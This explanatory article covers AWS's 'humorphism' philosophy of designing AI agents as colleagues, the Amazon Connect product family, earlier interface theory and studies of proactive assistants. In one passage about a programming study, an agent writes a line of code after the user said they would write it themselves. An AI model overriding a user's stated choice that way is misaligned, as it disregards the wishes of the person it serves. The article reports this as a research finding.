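# Humorphism: Amazon's design philosophy for AI that works like a colleague

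## What Amazon announced in April 2026

Humorphism is the name that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, gave in April 2026 to its way of designing AI products. The premise is that AI software should behave like a colleague, whereas older software behaves like a tool that someone has to operate. AWS introduced the word alongside a group of business products designed on this principle and sold under the name Amazon Connect. The products plan supply chains, interview job applicants, answer customers and take on paperwork in medical practices.

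AWS rents out computing power, storage and databases over the internet, and other companies run their own software on them. In the third quarter of 2026 it had sales of $45.98 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That was a little under a quarter of Amazon's total, but AWS's operating income of $17.77 billion was more than 60% of the $28.1 billion that Amazon (2026) reported for the whole company. Most of this business is infrastructure. Finished applications that office workers use directly have been a sideline for AWS, and Connect is one of the oldest.

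An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps of a task with little human direction. In the company's own explainer, AWS's *What are AI Agents?*, a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the actions. The example given there comes from a contact centre, the department that handles a company's calls and messages. The agent puts questions to the customer, looks up internal documents and replies with a solution, or passes the query to a person if it cannot resolve it. What separates this from the AI features already common in office software is the carrying out. An agent plans a sequence of actions, executes them, monitors the results and adjusts, as the analyst firm Lopez Research put it in Lopez Research's *Amazon Connect Is Now a Family of Products That Adds Agentic AI*. (Call centres also use "agent" for the people who answer the phones, which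 makes some writing about Connect confusing.)

AWS uses "AI teammate" to mean an agent that remembers, takes initiative and learns from the people it works with. The term describes an ambition for the software more than a technical category, and AWS applies it broadly. For example, in *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026), the notice that announced the hiring product, the "AI teammate" is whatever produces the scores and evaluations that a recruiter reads.

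### From a call-centre system to four products

Amazon Connect went on sale in 2017. Amazon had built the technology to run its own customer service, and the first version was little more than a telephone system with a router that sent hundreds of thousands of calls a day to available staff. Customers paid for what they used, which was unusual in that market. AWS later added language processing and sentiment analysis, which estimates a caller's mood, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS accelerates enterprise agentic automation with expanded Amazon Connect portfolio* (2026). By December 2025, Connect was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, GeekWire reported. Its users included Capital One, Hilton, State Farm and Air Canada.

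On 28 April 2026, at an event in San Francisco called "What's Next with AWS", Amazon expanded Connect from one product to a family of four. AWS chief executive Matt Garman appeared on stage with other AWS executives and leaders from OpenAI. The event also covered an office assistant named Amazon Quick and a deal to offer OpenAI's models through AWS. In its roundup of the day, AWS (2026) described all four Connect products but did not use the word humorphism.

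| Product | Work it takes on | Status on 28 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Customer | Serves a company's customers by voice, chat and other digital channels | The original Amazon Connect under a new name, with new set-up tools |
| Connect Decisions | Forecasts demand for goods and proposes responses to supply disruptions | New |
| Connect Talent | Interviews applicants by voice and scores their answers, for employers hiring in bulk | New, in preview |
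| Connect Health | Verifies patients, manages appointments and drafts clinical notes | Launched earlier in 2026 |

Only two of the four products were new that day, and one of those had a predecessor. Colleen Aubrey, the AWS executive in charge of these products, had told GeekWire in December that an existing product called AWS Supply Chain was due for "a pivot" towards planning by agents, and Connect Decisions appears to be the result. Connect Talent was more of a departure, and it was also the least finished of the four. AWS offered it from two US data-centre regions as a preview, a version that customers can ask to try before general release. In the launch text, Amazon named two companies already using Connect Decisions, Wells Vehicle Electronics and TVS Motors, but no outside company using Connect Talent.

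Amazon cited its own experience instead of customers. It manages a supply chain of more than 400 million distinct items, hired 250,000 seasonal workers for the 2025 peak season, and runs a chain of medical practices, One Medical. This is good evidence that the company understands the problems, but weaker evidence that the products will work for other companies, since a retailer or manufacturer that buys them will have different data and systems and far less practice at running agents.

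The regrouping also had a commercial purpose. Pasquale DeMaio, who runs two of the four products, told the analyst Zeus Kerravala that he had not called Connect a contact centre for over two years. Buyers still did, and thought of it as "just about pipes". Amazon added "Customer" to the old product's name to make clear that Connect is an AI service. DeMaio also expected Connect Talent to be a "backdoor" through which personnel departments would discover the customer-service product, Kerravala reported in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Connect’s second act* (2026). A hiring interviewer and a demand forecaster have little in common as software, so humorphism helps justify selling them under one name. Lopez Research defended the shared brand partly on the ground that the products share a design philosophy.

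AWS has kept building on Connect Customer, the oldest of the four. On 30 November 2026 it announced features that guess why a customer is getting in touch, based on their purchase history and current activity on the company's website. AWS says these guesses are more than 90% accurate. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the AI agents could previously handle simple requests, such as checking the status of an order, but needed human help with a return or an insurance claim. With the update, an agent can handle a return through to the refund, and it calls in a person only when the amount exceeds the company's limit or the case needs human judgment.

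### The people who speak for the idea

Three executives account for nearly everything AWS has said in public about humorphism.

Colleen Aubrey is senior vice president of applied AI solutions, the part of AWS that makes business applications. Fisher (2026) notes in *Amazon Connect Is Now Amazon Connect Customer* that she wrote the launch text. The most quoted definition of humorphism is also hers.

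Hector Ouilhet Olmos is vice president of design in the same organisation. The Creative Factor's profile *Hector Ouilhet Olmos* presents humorphism as his own design philosophy, and he explains it to other designers. On the day of the launch, he summarised it to SiliconANGLE as "We want computers to adapt to people, not the other way around."

The third, DeMaio, is vice president of Amazon Connect Customer and Talent. He talks more about what the products do and where their role ends than about philosophy. He told Kerravala that in hiring, the AI does much of the screening and interviewing and then "hands off to a human recruiter".

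Aubrey had talked about AI as a co-worker for months before the April 2026 launch gave the approach a name and a set of products. In July 2025 she predicted "workforces of agents" and people who work with AI every day, in an interview published as SiliconANGLE's *AWS believes humans and AI can be workplace allies* (2025). That December, in a keynote at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference, she said that within a few years "agentic teammates can be essential to every team", as essential as the person at the next desk. She told GeekWire afterwards that a tool does one thing well, while a teammate takes responsibility for a whole objective, so the person beside it has to act as a manager who sets priorities, delegates, audits the work and gives feedback. SiliconANGLE's *Putting AI to work* (2026) quotes her as saying in San Francisco in April that "we need to build agentic teammates" and not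 "another pretty dashboard".

### Three claims in the official wording

Two phrases serve as the official definition of humorphism. Amazon told the Reuters reporter Greg Bensinger that it "adapts to how humans work, not the other way around", and Aubrey wrote in the launch text that AI should "work like a teammate, not a tool". The name echoes skeuomorphism, the practice of making software look like familiar physical objects.

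Both phrases are vague enough to cover several promises. "How humans work" can mean the procedures of a particular office or the way people treat one another when they work together, which are quite different things for software to adapt to. "Not the other way around" is also used in both senses, by Ouilhet Olmos about computers and people, and in the launch text about products and a team's existing routines. The promise to adapt to procedures can be called the workflow claim, and the promise to adapt to how people treat one another the behaviour claim. The executives' statements about voices add a third, the voice claim, and each of the three needs different evidence. This division is an interpretation of Amazon's statements and does not come from the company itself.

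The workflow claim is that the product fits the way a company already works. Aubrey wrote that most AI products force customers to rebuild their processes and then wait months for results, whereas the four Connect products "integrate into how your teams already work". This is the easiest of the three claims to check, because a customer can count the systems it had to replace and the weeks it spent on setup. Some evidence supports the claim. Connect Talent links to applicant tracking systems, the databases where HR departments keep applications, and Amazon reported that United Airlines went from first concept to live customer calls with Connect Customer in as little as three months, a process that usually takes six or more.

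After the April demonstrations, Lopez Research was unsure how Amazon's products would fit with the software large companies already use. Connect Decisions and Connect Talent generated demand plans and ran interviews themselves, which suggests that they would replace at least some of the planning and personnel software from suppliers such as SAP, Oracle and Workday. AWS had not made clear whether the older systems would feed data to its agents, call those agents as tools or run their own agents in parallel.

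AWS's own chief marketing officer, Julia White, has since complicated the claim. At the 2026 re:Invent conference, she said that customers who had pushed agents into their existing processes had not seen much better results. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent 2026* that she advised beginning with a blank sheet of paper: "Don't start from the processes and the systems you're on today." White was talking about AWS customers in general, not about Connect, and a product could fit into existing routines even if the larger gains require a redesign. Still, it is hard to promise buyers that nobody will have to change how they work while also telling them that the value lies in changing it.

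In her launch text, Aubrey claimed that Connect products behave like a good colleague, who speaks up on noticing that someone is stuck, waits when they are concentrating, and later applies what he or she has learned. She was describing this behaviour claim when she asked, in her interview with Bensinger, "How do we translate the human behaviors of working together into a product?" Ouilhet Olmos also emphasises behaviour. He told Roche (2026), in *Why Headless Needs Humorphism, According to AWS*, that people use a tool but collaborate with a teammate, which changes what they expect of the software. Evidence on the claim would include how often an agent interrupts at a bad moment and whether it still applies a correction several days later. A set-up time of three months is not evidence either way.

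Then there is the voice claim, that the agent sounds natural. Aubrey acknowledged to Bensinger that AWS was still refining Connect Talent to sound more convincingly human, and said there was "some art" to it. The claim matters only where an agent talks. Amazon's description of Connect Decisions mentions no voice at all, and Amazon counts it as a humorphic product all the same, so a human-sounding voice cannot be essential to the idea. It gets mixed in because Aubrey also describes humorphism as an attempt to "humanize" AI, a verb that covers both good manners and a pleasant voice. (It was an awkward verb for a company that had cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs since the previous October, as Bensinger pointed out.)

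A product can succeed on one of these claims and fail on another. Aubrey gave an example in December 2025, when she discussed Nova Sonic, the voice technology that AWS had added to Connect that year. She told GeekWire that it was "very close to being indistinguishable" from human conversation, and that its sophistication and empathy in complicated exchanges often surprised her. She was equally surprised when it failed at something as basic as spelling an address correctly. By this account, Nova Sonic does very well on the voice claim but poorly on the behaviour claim, because a colleague who gets an address wrong lets the team down regardless of tact or timing. The fluent voice may even make matters worse, since a caller who hears an assured and sympathetic answer has less reason to ask for the address to be read back.

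## From the desktop metaphor to the colleague metaphor

AWS supports the claim about behaviour with an argument about the history of the computer screen. In the 1980s, personal computers began to display a picture of an office, with documents in folders on a desktop and a wastebasket where users dragged files to delete them. Office workers could guess what these pictures were for, so they had less to learn. *The Humorphic Partnership* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) begins its account of humorphism with this example of skeuomorphism.

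In Amazon's launch text, Aubrey wrote that office objects made sense as an interface when computers were tools that people operated. But AI agents can "reason, remember, and act independently", she argued, so they need an interface that "mimics how people actually collaborate".

The argument shows a weakness of the desktop metaphor, since a screen full of folders is a poor place for an agent that has worked overnight to ask a question. It doesn't show that human collaboration is the only model for software that acts independently, or the best one. An airliner's autopilot also acts on its own, and its designers gave it dials, status lights and alarms.

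The colleague metaphor, like the desktop metaphor, relies on familiarity. Folders worked because people had handled real ones, and people have far more practice working with one another than with any office equipment. Ouilhet Olmos writes of collaboration patterns that "humans have refined for millennia", such as negotiating, interrupting, escalating a problem and sharing a silence. Familiarity is a reasonable starting point for a design, but it only shows that people will find an interface easy to pick up. The expectations they bring to it may still be wrong.

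Ouilhet Olmos gave Roche a further argument, about trust, in July 2026. People trust ordinary software because they can see it respond when they point at something with the mouse. An agent does most of its work out of sight, so trust "has to be built" some other way. Roche adds that it develops through repeated interactions, as the agent demonstrates competence. Ouilhet Olmos also dislikes the usual safeguard, a human in the loop who presses "accept" when a step is too dangerous for the machine, because people can contribute much more than a click. The desktop kept the work in view as well as looking familiar, and he is right that agents lose that visibility. But a plain record of what the agent did might replace it better than a good working relationship would.

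Ouilhet Olmos describes the change as a move from the "user interface" to the "human interface". He defines a user as a role that someone plays for a session, and a human as "a continuous self" with a history. He associates the user with two decades of software tuned for retention, clicks and time on task, and he wants software that recognises the same person from one week to the next. This is more ambitious than anything in the launch text, and it suits a personal assistant better than an office product. A supply planner, for example, occupies a role for most of the working day and may prefer software that has no information about the rest of their life.

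Aubrey asks a more practical question, which CGTN (2026) also reported, about how to "translate" human behaviours into a product. Ouilhet Olmos uses the same verb, and it fits because translation loses things. A colleague's habit of not interrupting can become a rule about when to send a notification, but the consideration behind the habit is lost.

### The origin of the word and the "10 foundations"

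The earliest dated public uses of "humorphism" are from 28 April 2026, the day of the launch, in Amazon's text, the Reuters report and SiliconANGLE's coverage. Three weeks later, Ouilhet Olmos wrote that he had been using the name "lately" in his design work, which suggests it was fairly new to him too.

The idea predates the name "humorphism". At re:Invent in December 2025, DeMaio said "It's not about artificial intelligence as a tool" and that AI should meet a workforce where it is, according to BizTech's *AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025). Aubrey also contrasted tools with teammates at the conference. Amazon AGI Lab, which works on AI models, has reached a similar position without using the term. In the lab's *Designing AI interfaces that align with how people actually work*, the researcher Dave August notes that two people change their relationship as they learn from each other, and concludes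 that successful interaction with AI needs "those same dynamics".

Ouilhet Olmos told The Creative Factor that people at first had "a bit of a hard time" understanding humorphism because it sounds so simple. His team released "10 foundations with inspirations and interfaces" to make its intent clearer, and he says people received them very well.

He has also explained the idea in talks. At one on 26 May 2026, he showed prototypes in which agents watched what a user was doing and offered relevant help. IDEO's *Humorphism* (2026), the design firm's summary of that session, describes the designer's job as shaping a relationship as well as an interaction, and warns of an overconfident assistant that barges in "where tact was required". Designers of desktop software never had to consider this kind of failure, because objects such as folder icons cannot be tactless.

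### Earlier versions of the argument

Two interface designers at Sun Microsystems had made much of this argument thirty years earlier. In *The Anti-Mac Interface*, Gentner and Nielsen (1996) asked what would happen if a designer broke each of Apple's published design principles for the Macintosh, much as mathematicians had arrived at non-Euclidean geometry by dropping an assumption. Both were devoted Macintosh users, but they thought its principles suited the machine of 1984, which had very little memory and no network, and whose buyers had never used a computer.

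One of those principles is direct manipulation, in which people act on a file by dragging it around the screen. This works well for a few files but is tedious for several hundred. Gentner and Nielsen complained that it turns the user into an assembly-line worker, when the user should be an executive giving high-level instructions. They made a similar complaint about the principle of user control, because it requires users to control even the dull or difficult jobs that anyone would prefer to delegate.

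Breaking the principles one after another produced a coherent design. In the Anti-Mac interface, people would give instructions largely in language, and the computer would hold much richer information about each document than its name and size. The display would be more varied, and the users would be experts. People and software agents would share control. Many of the article's comparisons come from working life. A good interface would work out a vague request with the user, as a reference librarian does, and would have the information about documents that a good secretary has. It would also report its progress as a supervisor expects an employee to, in detail at first and then less as confidence grows.

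Some of the details also overlap with humorphism. Gentner and Nielsen thought that adding these features one at a time to existing systems would not give the full benefit, and Aubrey makes the same point about building the Connect products from the ground up. Gentner and Nielsen also expected the real expressive power to come from combining language with pointing and examples. Ouilhet Olmos told The Creative Factor that one of the hardest problems in his work was getting the agent to follow the cursor so that it can identify what a person means by "this".

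The two designs are opposed on one point, the use of metaphors. This was the first Macintosh principle that Gentner and Nielsen rejected. Their example is a 1901 tractor that farmers steered with reins, because they knew how to drive a horse. Pulling on one rein turned the tractor, and pulling back on both stopped it. The design was easy to learn but a dead end, and cars ended up with controls of their own. Gentner and Nielsen wanted designers to work from the structure of computer systems and from people's real tasks. AWS has instead replaced the office metaphor with that of a colleague, so it is fair to ask whether the new metaphor will also be a dead end.

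The programmer Ian Bicking came even closer to humorphism in *Collaboration as a Skeuomorphism for Agents* (2014). He expected intelligent agents to be "chronically buggy". An agent that has to act when it is unclear what to do will sometimes do the wrong thing, such as buying airline tickets when its owner wanted concert tickets. The owner is also a kind of programmer, because they give the agent instructions, and they will think some of these through badly. To deal with these problems, Bicking suggested a log that ordinary people can understand and a habit of checking before doing anything important. People already report back to each other, admit when they are confused and confirm what they are about to do, and he proposed borrowing these customs for software.

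This gives a better reason for the colleague metaphor than AWS has given. Human working habits developed among people who make mistakes and misunderstand instructions, so they suit software that does the same. Bicking suggested that an agent should respect a "busy" status, and imagined a teaching mode in which the helper tells someone where to click. The Creative Factor illustrates humorphism with a very similar feature called "Walk Me Through It".

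Bicking's title is also more accurate than Ouilhet Olmos's description of humorphism as "post-skeuomorphic". Bicking defines a skeuomorphism as anything built to recall something familiar when the technology doesn't require it, and a program that behaves like a coworker fits that definition just as a desktop folder does. He also noticed a practical obstacle. People mostly work alone at a computer and coordinate through emails and short messages, so there are fewer good habits to copy than one might think.

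Humorphism is mostly a restatement as a theory of interfaces, and its originality lies in its products and its attention to how agents behave. Gentner and Nielsen admitted that their design was mostly impractical in 1996, and they expected computers that could hold a normal conversation to remain science fiction for some time. AWS can build on language models that do hold conversations, and it is selling the result to businesses. The earlier authors were mainly concerned with who controls what and how to catch errors, whereas Aubrey and Ouilhet Olmos give more attention to an agent's conduct, meaning when it should speak, when it should keep quiet and how it should take a correction.

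### What human metaphors highlight and hide

The colleague metaphor is one example of a wider habit of presenting language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and most agents, as if they were people. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) criticises this habit in general and does not discuss Amazon. It argues that every metaphor draws attention to some similarities and away from some differences, which does no harm as long as people remember that it is a metaphor, but that many people have forgotten this with language models.

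A human metaphor highlights what a chatbot has in common with a person, mainly that it takes turns and answers fluently. It hides how the answers depend on patterns in training data and the aims of the company that deployed the system, as well as the human labour and electricity behind them. Much of this comes from the design of the screen rather than the words on it, according to So and colleagues. Chatbots inherited the layout of messaging apps, and their blinking dots make computation look like reflection. When the researchers examined Claude's opening screen in January 2026, the notice that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes was in the smallest type on the page.

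They fear that such cues build trust early on and that this trust later turns into a belief that the system really is a person, and they point to reported cases of delusion and suicide. Those cases are very different from a planner reviewing late shipments, but another of their concerns applies directly to offices. People can only judge an AI's answer critically if they know enough to check it. An experienced planner can often tell that a forecast is absurd, but a recruiter who missed an interview can only check the score against the transcript.

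So and colleagues call their work a design provocation and did not test any of it on users. The work offers criteria for a better metaphor and some deliberately strange examples. In their view, a useful metaphor would make the differences between people and machines as visible as the similarities, signal uncertainty, help people understand what the system is doing (generating text, revising it or reasoning) and leave them to decide when to rely on it.

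Some of their examples play down the human likeness. An interface might present itself as a data centre, or as a fire or generator that shows how much energy each answer uses. They also cite TalkTuner, a research interface that shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them. Other examples exaggerate the likeness until it becomes uncomfortable. One is Eyecam, a webcam shaped like a blinking, flesh-covered eye. Another is an imagined AI "employee" that claps loudly after everything the user types, to expose how hollow its praise is.

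Some of these ideas would be more useful at work than others. An energy gauge wouldn't help a planner decide which supplier to call, and people would soon tire of the clapping employee. But a display like TalkTuner's would be valuable in any product that learns from its users, because they could see and correct what it had inferred about them. Connect Decisions already meets one of the criteria, since it gives each proposed solution a projected cost and a confidence score. This way of signaling uncertainty departs from the colleague metaphor, because human colleagues don't attach a number to every suggestion.

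Ouilhet Olmos's essay contains most of AWS's reply to the general criticism. He writes that nobody needs to believe an AI is conscious to accept his argument, and that he is "not claiming personhood, rights, or human-equivalence". Software can copy the habits of people who work together, such as holding a question until someone has finished typing, without claiming to be a person.

This is a good answer to the charge that AWS makes false claims about its agents. It is less convincing about what people infer from the agents, which is what worries So and colleagues, because people respond to human cues whether or not anyone has made a claim. The word "teammate" is one of those cues. Ouilhet Olmos wants it to change what people expect, but he cannot choose which expectations it changes. Even in his own essay, he says that Alicia, the assistant he built for himself, is not a person, while his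 subtitle describes it as an AI that "became someone". The answer works well for an agent that sorts a planner's alerts, but much less well for one that interviews people aloud in a voice that AWS is trying to make more human.

### Where an agent is unlike a colleague

Gentner and Nielsen repeat a list of ways an interface metaphor can mislead. The new thing may lack a feature the familiar one has, have a feature the familiar one lacks, or share a feature that works differently. In their example, someone who thinks of a word processor as a typewriter would not look for the "replace" command. The colleague metaphor has all three problems.

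An agent lacks accountability. When human colleagues make a bad decision, their employer can demand an explanation, refuse a promotion or dismiss them, and knowing this affects how they work. An agent can produce an explanation, and its operator can switch it off, but it has no job or reputation to lose. The responsibility stays with people and companies, a fact that So and colleagues want interfaces to make visible. The word "teammate" obscures this by suggesting that the agent could take a share of the blame.

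AWS has not been consistent about how much responsibility the AI takes. The teammate that Aubrey described to GeekWire takes responsibility for a whole objective. But Roche later described the redesigned Connect as having agents do much of the operational work while humans provide guidance and accountability, and SiliconANGLE's Zeus Kerravala understood from DeMaio's description of Connect Talent that people still make the final decision. Only the later version, in which people remain accountable, is workable. It fits Aubrey's other comparison, in which the person is a manager, better than it fits two colleagues working side by side.

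Colleagues also have interests of their own, such as getting credit, better pay and free evenings. These interests cause a good deal of trouble in teams, and an agent avoids some of it because it doesn't compete for promotion. But the same interests make people useful as a check on one another. Someone who will have to live with a plan has a reason to object to it, and an overworked team usually complains before it breaks down. An agent's aims come instead from the company that trained the model, the vendor that built the product and the customer that set the goal. The metaphor fits worst in hiring, where the recruiter may come to see the AI interviewer as a teammate, but the applicant is dealing with a tool of the employer.

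People and agents both have competence, but it works differently in each. Bicking observed that collaboration depends on empathy, meaning that people understand what others are doing because they would do it in roughly the same way. People also infer one ability from another, so they assume that someone who can calm an angry customer can write down an address. Nova Sonic's trouble with addresses shows that this inference is unsafe with an agent, and people will make it more readily the more closely the agent resembles a colleague.

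Finally, an agent can run in many copies. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, November 2026) reported that thousands of autonomous agents had written every line of code in a new AWS product, an emulator that developers can run on their own machines. A person who directs that many agents cannot get to know each one or notice which ones seem unsure, and instead needs automatic tests, spot checks, spending limits and a way to stop them all at once. This is more like running a factory than working beside someone.

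A mistake also does more harm when an agent is copied. One human interviewer in a hundred who underrates quiet applicants affects only the people they interview, but if a hundred copies of one agent share that prejudice, every quiet applicant is underrated. The learning that Amazon advertises spreads in a similar way. When a planner adjusts a forecast, Connect Decisions applies the adjustment to similar products. Aubrey described this as what a good teammate would do, though a human teammate might also have asked whether the planner was sure.

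## How the agent is meant to behave at work

AWS promises that its agents will behave like good colleagues, which in practice means five habits. The agent sees what the user sees, speaks up when the user is stuck, waits when the user is concentrating, asks for the reason when the user disagrees with it, and remembers the answer. Most of these require the software to infer something about the user from indirect evidence, such as the position of the mouse pointer or the time since the user last typed. AWS has described the habits more fully than the methods behind them, and has published the most detail about Connect Decisions, its supply-chain product.

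### Seeing what the user sees

Many software companies have added AI by putting a chat panel beside the main screen. Ouilhet Olmos complained to The Creative Factor that such a panel doesn't reflect what the main screen shows. A planner who spots an odd figure in a table has to type out which product, week and warehouse it belongs to. If the agent could see the planner's screen and mouse pointer, the planner could point to the figure and ask why "this" is so high.

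For that to work, the software must identify where the pointer is, what is under it and what the person is asking, all at the same moment. It must also determine how much "this" covers, which could be one cell, a whole row or the trend across the table. The obvious failure is to treat the pointer as deliberate when the planner has just left it somewhere. The mistake may be hard to spot, because an explanation of the wrong row can sound as sensible as one of the right row. An agent could reduce the risk by highlighting whatever it is about to discuss.

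People also work differently when an agent can see what they are doing. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built an assistant called SpotMe that takes in a user's screen, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. They tried it on 16 people who were exploring a public dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States. One participant began highlighting text on purpose, knowing that the assistant looked for clicks. Another found that without the microphone they had to click and scroll more deliberately, which was tiring. So an agent that follows the pointer saves people some typing, but they have to move the pointer in ways the agent can interpret.

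A third participant worried that a husband might come in for a private conversation while the microphone was on, and wanted the assistant to filter that conversation out. An office worker might feel the same about a personal message in another window. Even so, nine of the 16 participants chose to leave all three channels on.

### Speaking up and holding back

The next two habits are a single decision, because a person who is stuck and a person who is concentrating can look the same. Both may sit for two minutes without touching the keyboard. A colleague at the next desk can see their face and probably knows what they have to finish by five o'clock, but the software has much less information.

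Some of SpotMe's users noticed this gap. The assistant showed them what it had observed and what it had concluded, and nearly all users found the display easy to follow, but five still questioned how it got from one to the other. One asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" and guessed that it might be timing clicks or looking for erratic cursor movements.

Connect Decisions avoids much of the problem by monitoring the supply chain instead of the planner. According to *Configuring Insights*, a page of AWS's user guide for the product, the customer defines metrics and rules that trigger an alert, and assigns a financial impact so the agent can rank the alerts. Customers can preview a rule on their own data before switching it on. A drop in a supplier's deliveries is far easier to detect than frustration. But the agent learns from it only that something needs attention, and the planner may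 be busy with something more urgent.

Waiting can go wrong too, because people can't tell a deliberate silence from a fault. One SpotMe user remembered wondering "why is it taking so long?", and another blamed lag. To fix this, Khan and colleagues added a panel called the Audit, which listed the moments when the assistant had considered speaking and decided against it, with its reasons. Several participants disagreed with particular decisions, and one responded, "Don't stay silent next time," but all 16 said the panel helped them understand the assistant's decisions.

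AI models also have trouble judging when to speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) replayed group chats and had models choose when to contribute, and they tended to come in too early.

### A rule for interrupting

The idea that software should have manners is much older than humorphism. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, describes a method for deciding when software should step in. His example was LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz wanted LookOut to have the sensibility of a "courteous butler", and it would nod and disappear if the user told it to go away.

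The method compares the expected utility of acting with that of doing nothing:

Expected utility of acting = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Expected utility of doing nothing = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Here G is a goal the user may have, such as getting help, and p is the probability that the user has it, given the evidence available to the software. A means that the software acts, and ¬ means "not". Each u is a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good an outcome is for the user. For example, u(A,¬G) is the utility of an unwanted interruption.

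The software should act whenever the first total is larger than the second. Setting the two equal gives the probability at which it makes no difference, which Horvitz calls p*:

p* = C ÷ (B + C)

B is the benefit of helping someone who wants help, or u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). C is the loss from bothering someone who doesn't, or u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G).

Suppose a planner has been looking at a late shipment for several minutes, and the agent puts the chance that they want help at 50%. These utilities are invented for the example:

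| | Planner wants help | Planner does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent speaks | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Agent stays silent | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Speaking is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, and silence is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.65, so the agent should speak. The threshold for speaking is 0.4 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), or 40%.

Now suppose the planner has a meeting in ten minutes and is halfway through a calculation, which lowers the value of an unwanted interruption from 0.6 to 0.1. The value of speaking falls to 0.50, and the threshold rises to 60%. The agent should wait, even though the planner is as likely to want help as before.

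Horvitz also considered having the agent ask first. A short question is less annoying than unwanted help, but it delays help that the user wants. Suppose a question is worth 0.8 to a planner who wants help and 0.85 to one who doesn't. If the two are equally likely, asking averages 0.825, which is better than either helping straight away or staying silent. The agent should stay silent when the probability that the planner wants help is below about 23%, ask when it is between 23% and 71%, and help straight away above that.

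An agent can delay an offer of help instead of dropping it. Horvitz timed how long people read a message before they were ready to open the calendar, and found that they took longer with longer messages. LookOut could therefore time its offer to the length of the message.

The rule also shows when an agent doesn't need to guess someone's state of mind. Ouilhet Olmos told The Creative Factor about an agent that answers patients' calls at UC San Diego Health. If it recognises that a caller is nervous, it asks them to repeat the appointment back before they hang up, so they can correct any mistake. He says this prevents a "massive amount" of missed appointments, though he gave no figures. The agent could misjudge the caller's mood, and plenty of calm people write down the wrong day. But an unnecessary read-back takes a few seconds, while a missed appointment wastes a clinician's time and leaves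 a patient untreated. Because C is so small compared to B, the threshold is close to zero, and the agent may as well ask everyone, just as air traffic controllers have pilots read back their clearances however relaxed they sound.

There is no public evidence that AWS uses Horvitz's rule in Connect or anywhere else. Researchers still work with the trade-off behind it. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026), a paper about assistants for shops, cites Horvitz and includes "Hold", meaning no intervention, among five options that the software compares. Horvitz also observed that designers or users can set the thresholds by hand, but that doing so implies a view about the utilities. Connect Decisions customers do this when they write alert rules. The user guide advises them to catch meaningful problems without generating too much noise, and a manager who sets a very sensitive rule in effect places little value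 on the planners' attention.

### What happened when researchers tried it

The formula needs an accurate probability, and an experiment with programmers shows how hard that is to estimate. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 people each complete three programming tasks with three versions of an AI assistant. The first version responded only to the user's prompts and comments. The second was a proactive agent, meaning it spoke or acted without being asked. The third was also proactive, and it showed its own cursor in the editor and attached conversations to particular lines of code.

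Participants found the proactive agents easier to understand but more disruptive. They took about 35 seconds on average to interpret a response from the first version and about 19 or 20 seconds with the other two, probably because the proactive help related to what they had just done. On a seven-point scale of disruption, they rated the first version 1.6, the second 4.6 and the third 3.8. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so the visible cursor may not have made the agent less disruptive. Eight people did say the cursor made them more aware of what the agent was doing. Several participants felt more efficient with a proactive agent, but task times averaged about 17 minutes and did not differ significantly between the versions.

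The agents stepped in 398 times. Participants engaged with the help in 53% of cases, ignored or missed it in 35%, and found it disruptive in 12%. The agents did best at natural breaks in the work, such as when someone ran the program. They did badly when they treated inactivity as a sign of low mental workload, because people who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. Selected text was another poor clue, since some programmers highlight code just to focus on it. An agent designed to detect when someone is stuck could easily rely on either signal.

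The results also support part of AWS's argument, because initiative does seem to make software feel like a teammate. Participants rated the proactive versions as more like a programming partner and less like a tool. Even some of the annoyances felt human. When one programmer told the agent that they would write a line themselves, it replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote it. But this sense of partnership came with more disruption and no measurable gain in speed, so customers can't take it as a sign that an agent is useful. However, the randomised experiment in *Need Help?* (2024) found that proactive assistants generally increased the number of programming tasks people completed.

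A field study found something similar about timing. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days of ordinary work. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions the assistant offered just after a commit, when a developer saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. Supply planning has similar breaks, such as just after a planner releases an order, and an agent can detect them without guessing at anyone's mood.

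A natural break is only a rough guide to good timing. In a week-long trial reported in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers felt that the timing was good when the help matched what they were trying to do at that moment. Preferences also vary. At the end of their sessions with SpotMe, seven participants would have let it help directly, four wanted it to ask first and two wanted it to stay silent until called. The other three said it depended on the situation, and two of them wanted direct help with unfamiliar material but a question first once they knew their way around. The participants had used a prototype for only 90 minutes and might choose differently after a month, but their answers suggest that a company that imposes one setting on a whole planning team will get it wrong for many of its members.

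### Asking why, and remembering the answer

Connect Decisions is the fullest example of the last two habits. Ouilhet Olmos described a shoe company with a disruption upstream. The agent spots the disruption and asks whether to optimise for cost or speed. If the planner rejects its recommendation and chooses speed, the agent says "Help me understand your reasoning", saves the answer as a skill and asks fewer questions next time.

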